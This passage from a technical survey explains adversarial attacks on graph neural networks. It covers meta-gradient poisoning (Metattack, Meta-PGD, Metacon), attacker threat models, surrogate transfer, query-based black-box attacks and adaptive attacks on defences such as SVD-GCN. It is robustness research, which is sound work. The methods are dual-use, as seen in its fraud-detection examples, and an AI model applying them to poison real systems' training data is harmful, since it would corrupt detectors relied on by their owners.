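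The attack needs about half a million evaluations of altered graphs at the default settings. An attacker with a copy of the model can run that many. On PubMed, the two attacks did about equally well when each had less than a minute to run. An attacker who has to send each altered graph to another company's system probably could not send that many.

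## Attacks that account for retraining

In the five-node graph, the edge a–u has no effect on a fixed model but makes a retrained one misclassify the target. An attacker who studies only a fixed model cannot find such an edge, and one who retrains the model for every candidate needs millions of training runs. Zügner and Günnemann instead differentiate through the training process, which shows how a slight change to any edge would affect the attack loss after retraining.

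### The two terms of the derivative

Let s be the strength of one edge, so that s = 0 means no edge and s = 1 a full one. The attack loss depends on s in two ways, because the edge changes what the model reads and also which parameters θ the learner ends up with. By the chain rule,

dL_atk/ds = ∂L_atk/∂s + ∇_θ L_atk · dθ/ds

The meta-gradient is the sum of two terms. The first, the direct term, holds the parameters fixed, so it is the gradient an evasion attacker would use. The second, the parameter term, multiplies the change in each parameter by that parameter's effect on the attack loss.

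The difficult part is dθ/ds, since training has no formula for its result. But training is a sequence of simple steps, and each step can be differentiated. Suppose the learner uses gradient descent with learning rate α, starting from random weights θ⁽⁰⁾ that do not depend on the graph. The first two steps are

θ⁽¹⁾ = θ⁽⁰⁾ − α ∇_θ L_train(θ⁽⁰⁾; s)
θ⁽²⁾ = θ⁽¹⁾ − α ∇_θ L_train(θ⁽¹⁾; s)

In the first step, s appears only inside the training gradient. Write bₜ for the rate at which the training gradient at θ⁽ᵗ⁾ changes with s when the weights stay put. Then

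dθ⁽¹⁾/ds = −α b₀

In the second step, s appears inside the gradient again, but it has also moved θ⁽¹⁾, the point where the learner evaluates that gradient. The Hessian Hₜ, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, gives the effect of such a move. Therefore

dθ⁽²⁾/ds = dθ⁽¹⁾/ds − α ( b₁ + H₁ dθ⁽¹⁾/ds ) = (I − αH₁) dθ⁽¹⁾/ds − α b₁

Every later step has the same form:

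dθ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾/ds = (I − αHₜ) dθ⁽ᵗ⁾/ds − α bₜ

Writing out the training steps like this is called unrolling. Zügner and Günnemann write the recursion more compactly, combining bₜ and the Hessian term into one total derivative.

As the strength of the edge a–u rises from zero, node a's value h_a starts to fall at a rate of 7. The training loss of the one-parameter model has H = 8.5 and bₜ = 14(1 − wₜ). With w₀ = 0 and α = 0.05, two steps of training give w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 0.39. The recursion gives a slope of −0.70 for w₁ and 0.575 × (−0.70) − 0.05 × 10.5 = −0.93 for w₂. The target's score is 6w, so after two steps it falls at a rate of 5.57. If the learner trains to convergence, the slope of w settles at −0.68 and the score falls at a rate of 4.07. The direct term is zero in both cases.

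Running the recursion forwards is hopeless for a real graph, because it needs a separate dθ/ds for each pair of nodes. On Cora-ML, with the 20,153 weights of the linearised GCN, that would be about 80 billion numbers. Attackers run it backwards. They start with r_T = ∇_θ L_atk at the last step T and compute

rₜ = (I − αHₜ) rₜ₊₁, parameter term = −α Σₜ rₜ₊₁ · bₜ, summing from t = 0 to T − 1.

The vectors rₜ are the same for every edge, so a single backward pass covers all pairs. The pass uses Hessian-vector products rather than the full Hessian, and each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

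### Metattack

The attack that Zügner and Günnemann built on this derivative is known as Metattack. It uses the linearised GCN as a surrogate and works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and keep its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as guessed labels.
2. Draw new random starting weights and train the surrogate on the current version of the graph, for 100 steps in the main experiments.
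3. Compute the attack loss and backpropagate it through all the training steps. This gives a derivative for every pair of nodes.
4. Multiply each derivative by 1 − 2Aᵤᵥ. This leaves it alone if the edge is missing and reverses its sign if the edge exists, since the only possible change is then a removal.
5. Flip the pair with the highest score among those that Φ(G) allows, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

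The Meta-Self variant computes the attack loss on unlabelled nodes with guessed labels, and Meta-Train uses the training loss.

The scores are still derivatives, so they can be wrong about the effect of a full flip. The comparison below shows the slope of the target's score for four edges of the five-node graph, computed with a fully trained model, and the actual change after flipping each edge and retraining.

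| Edge added | Direct term | Parameter term | Sum | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 0 | −2.55 | −2.55 | −4.53 |
| a–u | 0 | −4.07 | −4.07 | −3.99 |
| b–t | −8.24 | +7.64 | −0.60 | −3.29 |
| t–u | −7.35 | 0 | −7.35 | −3.68 |

The prediction for a–u is nearly perfect only by luck. Of the ten possible flips, a–b does the most damage, but its derivative ranks only fifth. An attacker relying on the derivatives would flip t–u, which also makes the model misclassify the target, but by a smaller margin.

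Metattack needs only one training run and one backward pass per flip, or 399 of each for a 5% budget on Cora-ML. The time for each flip grows with T × N², because the derivative covers every pair at every step. Memory grows with N² + T|θ|, where |θ| is the number of weights, since the backward pass needs the weights from every step. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that an ordinary graphics card could handle about 20,000 nodes. In practice the software also stores intermediate results from each step. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) reports 5.5 GB of memory use for a version of Cora with only 2,485 nodes.

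### The 2019 results

Zügner and Günnemann tested the attack on five random splits into labelled and unlabelled nodes, and trained each victim model ten times per attack. These are the misclassification rates (%) of a GCN trained on graphs with 5% of the edges changed.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| First-order version | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
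| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Summed gradients, training loss | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| Summed gradients, both losses | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") is a simple baseline that removes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them. It does much less damage than Metattack, even though it uses the true labels of all the nodes, which Metattack does not have. On Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges with Metattack was enough to make the GCN perform worse than a logistic regression that ignores the graph.

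The damage depends heavily on the budget. On Cora-ML, Meta-Self raised the misclassification rate to 17.0% with 1% of the edges changed, hardly more than with no attack, and to 34.5% with 10% changed. At 10%, Meta-Train overtook it with 37.3%, so using guessed labels is not always better.

The length of the simulated training also affects the attack's strength, but not in a consistent direction. With 10 steps instead of 100, Meta-Self became weaker on Citeseer (29.9%) and PolBlogs (17.4%) but stronger on Cora-ML (29.7%). Following the surrogate's training more closely need not improve the attack, because the victim is a different model and starts from different weights.

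About 81% of Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML were additions, and most of these joined nodes of different classes. This cannot fully explain the damage, because DICE adds the same kind of edge. Zügner and Günnemann also compared path lengths, degrees and how central the new edges were, but found only slight tendencies and did not determine what makes these edges so harmful.

### Leaving out the parameter term

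The simplest way to save time and memory is to treat the trained weights as constants. This first-order version still retrains the surrogate after each flip but backpropagates only through the final prediction, so it is an evasion attack against a model that keeps being updated. In the five-node graph, it gives a–u a derivative of zero however often the attacker retrains. Accordingly, it performs poorly in the table, where its result on Cora-ML is 0.6 percentage points above no attack, compared with 7.9 for Meta-Self.

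The first-order version, which leaves out the parameter term, is exact for a max-min problem with a perfect learner. In that case the attacker and the learner share a loss, and training reaches an exact minimum, so ∇_θ L_atk = ∇_θ L_train = 0. The parameter term is a multiple of this gradient, so it vanishes, and the direct term is the whole derivative. Meta-Train also uses a shared loss, but its surrogate stops training after 100 steps, where the gradient need not be zero.

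The alternating method of Xu and colleagues relies on this special case. The flips are fractions during the search, as in their evasion attack. Each round updates the learner's weights with 20 gradient steps on the current fractional graph, then updates the graph with one projected step while the weights are held constant. The weights carry over from one round to the next, whereas Metattack retrains them from scratch. On the models retrained within the attack, the method was about as strong as Meta-Self. With the cross-entropy loss, the misclassification rate was 30.8% on Cora, against 29.6% for Meta-Self, and 37.5% on Citeseer, against 39.7%.

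The comparison is weak evidence, because those retrained weights may be suboptimal. Mujkanovic and colleagues report that alternating optimisation does worse than computing an evasion attack and reusing its changes for poisoning. This is plausible for an attacker who cares about the test nodes, because the two losses then differ and the parameter term, which alternating updates omit, no longer vanishes.

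The first-order version is still used for backdoors. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* trains a surrogate for a few steps on the backdoored data, then treats its weights as constants when updating the network that generates the triggers. Ignoring how the triggers change the weights probably does less harm here than in Metattack, because the attacker also attaches the trigger at test time, and the direct term captures this essential part of the attack.

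### Cheaper approximations

Zügner and Günnemann also tried adding up direct gradients over the whole of training:

Σₜ [ λ ∇_A L_train(θ⁽ᵗ⁾) + (1 − λ) ∇_A L_self(θ⁽ᵗ⁾) ]

L_self is the loss on the unlabelled nodes with guessed labels, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The attacker treats the weights at each step as constants, which avoids computing second derivatives and storing the training trajectory, but the running time is similar. The sum points in the direction that, on average, raised the loss most during training, though it is not strictly an approximation of the meta-gradient.

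This works much better than the first-order version. With λ = 1, it nearly matched Meta-Train on Cora-ML and beat it on Citeseer. The five-node graph suggests why the training loss is useful. The edge a–u does not touch the target, so a loss on the target alone gives the edge no gradient. But the edge makes it harder to fit the labelled node a, which immediately raises the training loss. On PubMed, where the full meta-gradient would have needed too much memory, a version with λ = 0 and 30 training steps raised the misclassification rate from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% for DICE.

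Another approach keeps the parameter term but shortens training to a single step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, train a surrogate once on the clean graph and approximate retraining by

θ̂ = θ − α ∇_θ L_train(θ; A)

The parameter term is then −α times a mixed second derivative, multiplied by v = ∇_θ L_atk(θ̂). They avoid second derivatives by shifting the weights a small distance δ along v in both directions and comparing two ordinary gradients:

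[ ∇_A L_train(θ + δv) − ∇_A L_train(θ − δv) ] / 2δ

The attack optimises a flip probability for every edge and samples discrete edge flips only at the end, so it takes the same time for any budget. It was nearly as strong as the best earlier attacks, ran more than six times faster, and used about an eleventh of the memory.

However, a single step underweights the parameter term. In the five-node graph with α = 0.05, one step covers 42.5% of the distance to the new optimum, so the parameter term for a–u is −1.73 instead of −4.07. The direct terms keep their full size. An attacker who uses this approximation will therefore favour edges that would also work in an evasion attack, unless α is large enough to compensate.

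*Attack by Unlearning* (2026) uses the same shortcut for an attack that does damage only when the model's owner removes the influence of certain nodes from the trained model. Exact removal would require retraining, so the attacker estimates the new parameters with a one-step formula and, as in Metattack, uses a surrogate's predictions in place of the missing labels. Defenders can use these methods too. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) aims to keep the real edges private by using a meta-gradient through a few training steps to find a substitute graph that trains an equally accurate model.

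### Differentiating at the optimum

If training converges, the attacker does not need its history. At a minimum θ* the training gradient is zero, and it must remain zero when s changes slightly and the minimum moves along with it. Differentiating this condition gives

H dθ*/ds + b = 0, and therefore dθ*/ds = −H⁻¹ b

where H and b are the Hessian and the mixed derivative at θ*. This is the implicit function theorem, and it is essentially how Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines in 2012. For the edge a–u, b = 14 × (1 − 0.588) = 5.76 and H = 8.5, which gives the slope of −0.68 found above. The attacker doesn't have to invert H. It is enough to solve Hz = ∇_θ L_atk for one vector z, after which the parameter term for each edge is −z · b. Memory no longer depends on the number of training steps.

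The theorem requires a smooth training loss, an exact stationary point and an invertible Hessian. GNNs can violate all three conditions. ReLU has a kink at zero, which can make the loss non-smooth, and most training stops before reaching an exact stationary point. The linearised GCN has a singular Hessian because adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the predictions unchanged. A penalty on large weights makes the linear model's Hessian invertible, but a GCN with hidden layers may still stop at a saddle point or on a flat stretch of its loss.

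Two recent papers outside graph learning describe problems with the second condition. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) points out that attacks based on the theorem must train the model to a stationary point before every update of the poisoned data, and unrolls a shortened training run instead. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) compares the two approaches on classifiers that run a short optimisation on each input. The implicit gradient used less memory but gave weaker attacks, because it applies at a fixed point that the short optimisation never reaches. The same problem could affect a GCN trained for a limited number of steps.

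### Exact gradients for long training runs

Unrolling now takes much less memory than it did in 2019. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents REPLAY, an algorithm that relies on deterministic training runs being repeatable. It saves the model at a few points and recomputes the states in between when the backward pass reaches them. With T steps split into k segments at each level, REPLAY stores on the order of k log_k T states and runs training 1 + log_k T times. For 1,024 steps and k = 2, it stores roughly 20 states instead of 1,024 but runs training 11 times. The gradient is exact, and the method works for models with billions of parameters.

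Even an exact gradient can be useless if the result of training changes too abruptly with the data. Engstrom and colleagues found that, for this reason, the gradients of standard training routines were often infinite or pointed in unhelpful directions. They had to modify the routines to make the result vary more smoothly. Using exact gradients and the modified routines, they poisoned the image dataset CIFAR-10 so that accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

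It is unclear how much of this applies to graphs. REPLAY reduces the T|θ| term in Metattack's memory use but not the N² term, which dominates on large graphs. An attacker can choose a smoother training routine for the surrogate but not for the victim. An attacker can also change images in small steps but must add or remove an edge entirely.

A search without gradients would avoid the problem of full flips. *EvA* tested its genetic algorithm only for evasion, where each evaluation runs the model once. For poisoning, each of its 512,000 evaluations would require a training run. At one second per run, the search would take about six days, which is slow but feasible for a graph the size of Cora-ML.

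### Meta-PGD

Metattack chooses its flips one at a time, and an early mistake can permanently use up part of the budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced this greedy search with projected gradient descent and called the result Meta-PGD. It works like the evasion version, except that in every round the attacker trains the model on the graph with fractional edges and backpropagates the attack loss through training, so the gradient includes the parameter term. All the flip probabilities can rise and fall until the end, so the attacker can revise early choices. The number of training runs depends on the number of rounds rather than the number of flips. However, a greedy attack with a large budget also produces an attack for every smaller budget, while Meta-PGD has to be rerun for each one.

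The method may not converge if all probabilities start at zero, so Mujkanovic and colleagues sometimes start from the changes found by another attack. Against the ProGNN defence, the search stalled quickly unless it began with a graph that Meta-PGD had already optimised against an ordinary GCN. They also had to drop one part of ProGNN's training loss that has no usable derivative, but they kept the complete defence for the final test. Metattack is also sensitive to how training is simulated, and replacing the Adam optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent could make it stronger.

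In their experiments, attacks that unroll training almost always did more damage than evasion attacks reused for poisoning. Meta-PGD was often, but not always, stronger than Metattack. They ran both and kept whichever did better at each budget.

### Why the flips gather around labelled nodes

Yoon and colleagues noticed that Metattack almost never adds or removes an edge between two unlabelled nodes. They changed 5% of the edges of Citeseer, where 10% of the nodes had labels, counted the changes of each kind, and averaged the counts over several runs.

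| Nodes in the pair | Share of all pairs | Metattack | Projected gradient descent, fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labelled | 1% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| One labelled | 18% | 177.5 | 54.0 |
| Neither labelled | 81% | 0.5 | 121.5 |

Three later attacks that also use meta-gradients showed the same pattern.

The parameter term causes this, because it contains bₜ, the effect of an edge on the training gradient, and the training loss covers only labelled nodes. In the five-node graph, t–u joins two unlabelled nodes, and its parameter term is exactly zero. In a two-layer GCN, such an edge can still influence training if one end is next to a labelled node, but usually less than an edge that touches the labelled node. When Yoon and colleagues measured the two terms separately, the direct term was about equally large for all three kinds of pair, while the parameter term was much larger for pairs with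 a labelled node. Labelling more nodes also led to more flips between unlabelled nodes.

They call this preference a bias and argue that it makes the attacker overlook four-fifths of the pairs. But the preference could also be correct, because poisoning works through training, and edges near labelled nodes affect training most. Removing the parameter term spread the flips more evenly but made the attack considerably weaker. The evasion attack in the table also spreads its flips widely, yet on Cora a GCN retrained on the graph it produced was as accurate as one trained on the clean graph.

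Their correction, Metacon, keeps the parameter term but adds a contrastive loss for the unlabelled nodes to the surrogate's training loss. The attacker makes a second copy of the graph with some edges randomly removed, and trains the surrogate to give each node similar class probabilities in both copies and to give different nodes different probabilities. Unlabelled nodes now contribute to bₜ. The attack loss stays the same. In a simplified setting with balanced classes and no ReLU, Yoon and colleagues prove that the contrastive loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy, so lowering it serves roughly the same goal as ordinary training.

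Comparing every node with every other takes 22.4 GB on Cora, about four times as much as Metattack. A second version, Metacon-D, compares the columns of the probability table instead of its rows, that is, classes instead of nodes, and needs only 6.3 GB. Converted to misclassification rates (%), the results for a GCN with 5% of the edges changed are:

| | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
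| No attack | 16.4 | 26.1 | 5.0 | 14.7 |
| Metattack | 23.1 | 34.1 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| Metacon-D | 24.7 | 36.1 | 24.8 | 24.3 |

Metacon-D is ahead on all four graphs, but only by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations over five runs are mostly around one point. It also has extra settings, which Yoon and colleagues tuned by grid search. The improvement is probably real, at least on Citeseer, and the labelled nodes appear to be a good place to attack whether or not it is.

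Including the unlabelled nodes is not enough on its own. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with one that trains the surrogate to predict missing edges, a task that the victim never trains on, the attack on Citeseer became weaker than plain Metattack, with a misclassification rate of 29.8%.

Large graphs remain difficult for all of these attacks. For Reddit, a network of 231,443 nodes, Yoon and colleagues cut the graph into pieces of at most 3,000 nodes, attacked each piece separately and combined the changes. Changing 0.05% of the edges, about 5,800 flips, lowered accuracy from 95.17% to 95.04% under Metattack and to 94.94% under Metacon-D.

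## What each threat model assumes the attacker knows

Metattack simulates a training run, but the attacker may not know which model the victim will train or with what settings. An evasion attacker can also lack information, such as the weights of a model that runs on someone else's servers. Whether an attack comes before or after training therefore doesn't determine what the attacker knows.

### White-box, gray-box and black-box access

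Jin and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, the graph with its features, and the training labels. A gray-box attacker has limited knowledge of the victim model, typically the training data and labels but not the parameters. A black-box attacker knows neither the parameters nor the training labels, but can see the graph and query the model by submitting an input and reading the output.

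An attacker at any level of knowledge can attempt either poisoning or evasion, as the examples in the table show. The black-box evasion attack comes from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), and the others appeared in earlier sections.

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Projected gradient descent (Xu and colleagues) | Alternating updates (Xu and colleagues) |
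| Gray-box | Nettack against a fixed model | Nettack followed by retraining; Metattack |
| Black-box | Reinforcement learning (Dai and colleagues) | Attack on node embeddings (Bojchevski and Günnemann) |

Some papers use these terms differently. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, black-box attackers can only query the model on some samples, so they generally cannot poison it. Jin and colleagues' black-box attacker can see the graph, which is enough to poison an embedding model that uses no labels. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) calls a method white-box if it uses the victim's internals, such as its gradients, and black-box otherwise. By that definition, Nettack and Metattack are black-box because they take their gradients from a surrogate.

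The labels fit poisoning badly because the attacker acts before the parameters exist, and so cannot have "access to the parameters". It is clearer to list what the attacker has to know.

### What full knowledge includes

The table shows what an attacker needs in order to compute the attack loss exactly, and what changes when the attacker uses a surrogate.

| Item | Evasion | Poisoning | With a surrogate |
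|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | Yes | No, the attacker computes them | Replaced |
| Architecture | Yes, to run the model | Yes | Replaced by a guess |
| Graph at prediction time | Yes | Yes (often the training graph) | Still needed |
| Training graph | No | Yes | Still needed |
| Training labels | No | Yes | Still needed |
| Learning procedure (loss, optimiser, stopping rule) | No | Yes | Replaced by a guess |
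| Hyperparameters, such as layer sizes and learning rate | No | Yes | Replaced by a guess |
| Random seed | No, if predictions are deterministic | Yes | Replaced by the attacker's own |
| Whether the learner will train on the altered data | No | Yes | Still assumed |

Evasion requires less knowledge because an attacker who has the trained parameters θ₀ doesn't need to know the labels or learning rate that produced them. A poisoning attacker needs those details to reproduce the training run. Poisoning also depends on the condition in the last row, that the learner trains on the altered graph, which the attacker can't ensure through computation. If the learner trains on a clean copy instead, the attack has no effect. Both attackers also need the true classes of the nodes they attack, or good guesses.

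Some gaps in this knowledge are harmless. In the five-node graph, adding the edge a–u makes the retrained model misclassify the target by turning w negative. Suppose the learner also penalises large weights by adding λw² to the training loss, and the attacker does not know λ. The solution becomes

w = (h_a − h_b) / (h_a² + h_b² + λ),

which has the same sign for every λ ≥ 0, so the attack works anyway.

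Other gaps in the attacker's knowledge can make the attack fail. With the edge a–u in place, no penalty and a learning rate of 0.05, each step of gradient descent replaces w with −0.3w − 0.1. A learner who starts from w = 0 and stops after two steps gets w = −0.07, and the attack succeeds. A learner who starts from w = 1 gets w = 0.02 after two steps and classifies the target correctly. If that learner takes a third step, w becomes −0.11 and the attack succeeds. An attacker who lacks only the starting weight, or only the number of steps, cannot tell whether the attack will succeed.

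### How far a surrogate carries over

Surrogates work because different models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses. Zügner and Günnemann assume that the attacker has the same data as the learner but does not know the victim's architecture. They used a linearised GCN to compute changes to the graph, then trained three victims on the changed graph: an ordinary GCN, a column network (another GNN), and a logistic regression on DeepWalk embeddings. The table shows misclassification rates (%) before and after Meta-Self changed 5% of the edges.

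| Victim | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 16.6 → 24.5 | 28.5 → 34.6 | 6.4 → 22.5 |
| Column network | 17.3 → 20.3 | 28.3 → 32.2 | 7.6 → 17.9 |
| DeepWalk | 20.3 → 28.1 | 34.8 → 34.6 | 5.3 → 59.0 |

The attack damaged both GNNs on every graph, though it damaged the column network less. Its effect on DeepWalk is much harder to predict. DeepWalk was unharmed on Citeseer, but on PolBlogs, which has only two classes, it did worse than random guessing.

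A poor match between surrogate and victim can also change which attack looks strongest. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* keeps each attack's surrogate fixed across victims, because a real attacker may not know the victim's architecture. PR-BCD, which used a GCN as its surrogate, beat Nettack against GCN victims in 10 of 15 combinations of graph and budget. Against GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA, three GNNs that combine neighbours' features in other ways, its evasion attacks no longer outperformed even the simple Fast Gradient Attack.

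### Seeing only part of the graph

The attacker still needs data to train a surrogate, and may not have the whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann tested this by giving Metattack only a subgraph. They started with the labelled nodes, which are 10% of the total, and added randomly chosen neighbours until they had 30% of all nodes. They ran the attack on this subgraph, copied the changes into the full graph and trained the victim models on it. The next table compares the resulting misclassification rates (%) with those of Meta-Self given the whole graph, both with 10% changes.

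| Victim and graph | No attack | Attacker sees 30% of nodes | Attacker sees all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora-ML | 16.6 | 21.2 | 34.5 |
| Column network, Cora-ML | 17.3 | 20.8 | 22.9 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 28.5 | 28.7 | 38.6 |
| Column network, Citeseer | 28.3 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

For the GCN on Cora-ML, the restricted attack added 4.6 percentage points of error, about a quarter of what the full attack added. On Citeseer it added 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. Zügner and Günnemann write that the restricted attack consistently increases the error, but their figures for the GCN on Citeseer do not support that. The column network was easier to harm with partial knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show why.

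The test also gives the attacker more useful information than a random 30% of the nodes would, because the subgraph includes every labelled node, and Metattack makes nearly all its changes at labelled nodes. A random 30% would leave out most of the labelled nodes and would probably give a weaker attack. On a payment network, a fraudster sees mostly their own transactions and is unlikely to know which accounts the company has labelled as fraudulent. The gray-box assumption may therefore be reasonable for citation networks, where papers and topics are public, but quite unreasonable for fraud detection.

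### Learning from the victim's answers

A fraudster may still be able to observe what the detector does, for instance by checking whether an account gets blocked. Dai and colleagues rank attackers by how much they can learn in this way:

1. The attacker can compute the model's gradients.
2. The attacker sees the model's confidence in its predictions.
3. The attacker sees only the predicted class.
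4. The attacker can query the model on some samples but must attack others.

All four attacks were tested on a fixed GCN, and each could delete one edge within two steps of the target node. The first follows the gradient. The second uses a genetic algorithm with 100 candidate graphs and 10 rounds. The third and fourth use reinforcement learning, in which a second GNN learns by trial and error to pick edges. Its reward is +1 if the victim misclassifies the target and −1 otherwise. To avoid scoring every pair of nodes, it chooses one end of the edge first and then the other.

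The results below are misclassification rates (%). Finance is a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, in which the GCN has to detect abnormal transactions.

| What the attacker uses | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 28.4 | 19.0 | 20.1 | 11.3 |
| Nothing (random deletion) | 32.4 | 21.5 | 21.0 | 12.6 |
| Gradients | 37.0 | 28.7 | 27.6 | 13.7 |
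| Confidences | 36.3 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 14.0 |
| Predicted classes | 37.3 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 14.6 |
| Exhaustive search | 37.5 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 14.8 |

Attacks that saw only the predicted class did about as well as attacks that had the gradients, and did better on Finance. So hiding the gradients does little to protect a model that answers queries freely. But the task was easy. The average node on Cora has four edges, so an attacker could probably try every candidate, which requires only predicted classes. The experiment doesn't measure how well queries replace gradients when an attacker may add edges and has millions of node pairs to choose from.

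The fourth attacker, which made no queries on its new targets, did worse. On a second set of test nodes in Cora, the misclassification rate was 19.8% with no attack, 21.6% with random deletion, 25.0% with the policy learned on the first set, and 29.2% with exhaustive search. The learned policy therefore raised the rate by about half of the maximum possible amount, which exhaustive search found.

More information did not always lead to a stronger attack. Dai and colleagues also attacked a model that classifies whole graphs by how many separate pieces they contain. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the accuracy of one version of this model fell from 92.6% to 73.9% under the gradient attack and to 61.0% under the attack that used only predicted classes. They suggest that summing over all the nodes makes the gradient similar for most edges. An attacker who has gradients can always ignore them and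 use queries, so the weaker result is due to the gradient method rather than the extra information.

Queries are far less useful for poisoning. The attacker can't see how an altered training graph affects the victim until the learner trains on it. A company that retrains monthly gives the attacker about twelve trials a year, whereas the genetic algorithm used about a thousand for each target. This is a good reason to doubt poisoning by queries alone, though it doesn't rule out an attacker who sees the training graph and simulates the rest.

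### Attacks designed for a particular defence

If the model is defended, the threat model must also specify whether the attacker knows how the defence works. An adaptive attack assumes full knowledge of the defence. A non-adaptive attack computes its changes against an ordinary GCN and then applies them to the defended model. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, nearly all earlier work on defences for GNNs had used only non-adaptive attacks. They sorted 49 defences by type, chose seven that covered the range of types, and designed adaptive attacks for each.

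The defence SVD-GCN shows what the extra knowledge is worth. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the graph. Nettack's edges mostly affect the weaker patterns, so the approximation removes them and the defence looks successful. An attacker who knows about the approximation can estimate how much of each new edge would survive it:

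LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W(A)

Here LRA is the low-rank approximation, δA contains the attacker's changes, and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The weight matrix W(A) has large entries for edges that fit the strongest patterns. It also gives the attacker usable gradients, unlike the approximation itself. The resulting attack favours edges to nodes with many neighbours. Changing 2% of the edges of Cora-ML reduced the accuracy of SVD-GCN to below 24%.

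Another defence, Jaccard-GCN, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. An attacker who knows this can restrict the search to edges that pass the filter. Researchers took about half an hour to produce a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days to produce one on SVD-GCN.

Adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. This is a relative drop in an area on a plot of accuracy against attack budget, not a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy. For global attacks, the area lies between the accuracy of the defended model under the strongest attack found and the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the edges. It stops where the two lines meet, because beyond that point the network that ignores the edges is more accurate. For attacks on single nodes, it is the whole area under the accuracy curve. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases,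 and almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN.

Attacks designed for one defence sometimes work against another, but in 15 of 16 comparisons the most damaging attack was the one designed for the model being attacked. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. Failing the test shows that a defence is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence that it is. SVD-GCN, for example, would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made to attack it.

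*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* ran PR-BCD both with a fixed surrogate and directly against defended models, and found only marginal differences. This seems to contradict the 40% finding, probably because running a standard attack on a defended model is a weak form of adaptation. Mujkanovic and colleagues had warned about this, and their attack on SVD-GCN worked because they replaced the part of the defence that made its gradients useless. The two studies also measure different things, since the benchmark attacks single nodes with one to five edge flips.

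The benchmark's simplest attack, L¹D-RND, picks new neighbours by their degree and features, without using gradients or a surrogate. It ranked last of seven attacks against undefended models on the citation networks, but against defended models it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. So when a sophisticated attack fails against a defence, the reason may be that its surrogate resembles the wrong model.

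### Random seeds and tuned victims

The random seed determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Some of the changes that Mujkanovic and colleagues transferred from an evasion attack on ProGNN worked only with the same seed, so they attacked several models at once. Training that many copies of ProGNN would have been very slow, so they left out a slow-to-compute penalty that pushes the learned graph towards low rank. This did not weaken the attack, so the attacker needed several approximate copies of the victim more than one exact copy.

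Hyperparameters also matter. Someone who deploys a model usually tries many settings and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy, whereas many attack papers use one default configuration. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* compared tuned and untuned victims. For SGA, an attack that searches only a small subgraph around the target, tuning changed the poisoning misclassification rate on GIN by an average of 15.27 percentage points across budgets. That is about half the roughly 30% that the stronger attacks achieve against a GCN on Cora with one flip.

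Tuning generally made victims more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but on PubMed it sometimes made them more robust, especially GraphSAGE. An experiment on an untuned model can therefore overestimate or underestimate how vulnerable the tuned model would be. The purpose of the tuning also matters. The benchmark tuned for accuracy on clean data. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned both their defences and the GCN used for comparison to resist adaptive attacks without losing accuracy, so that they would not dismiss a defence merely because its authors had chosen poor settings.

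### How much knowledge to assume

The main argument for assuming full knowledge is that a stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound on robustness. When a weak attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attacker may have known too little. Mujkanovic and colleagues add that a model which survives a fully informed attacker probably has few weaknesses that a real attacker could exploit, and that testing this way may spare its owner an arms race. They place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the defence.

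Real attackers, however, rarely know so much. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider transfer attacks relevant to security for that reason. The benchmark paper calls white-box access "a strong but often unrealistic assumption" and chooses gray-box attacks as a compromise. It excludes attacks built to circumvent a particular defence, on the grounds that neither side knows the other's model or strategy in practice. A bank deciding how much to spend on protection needs to estimate the likely damage, and an estimate based on an attack that requires its private transaction graph and model weights may be far too high.

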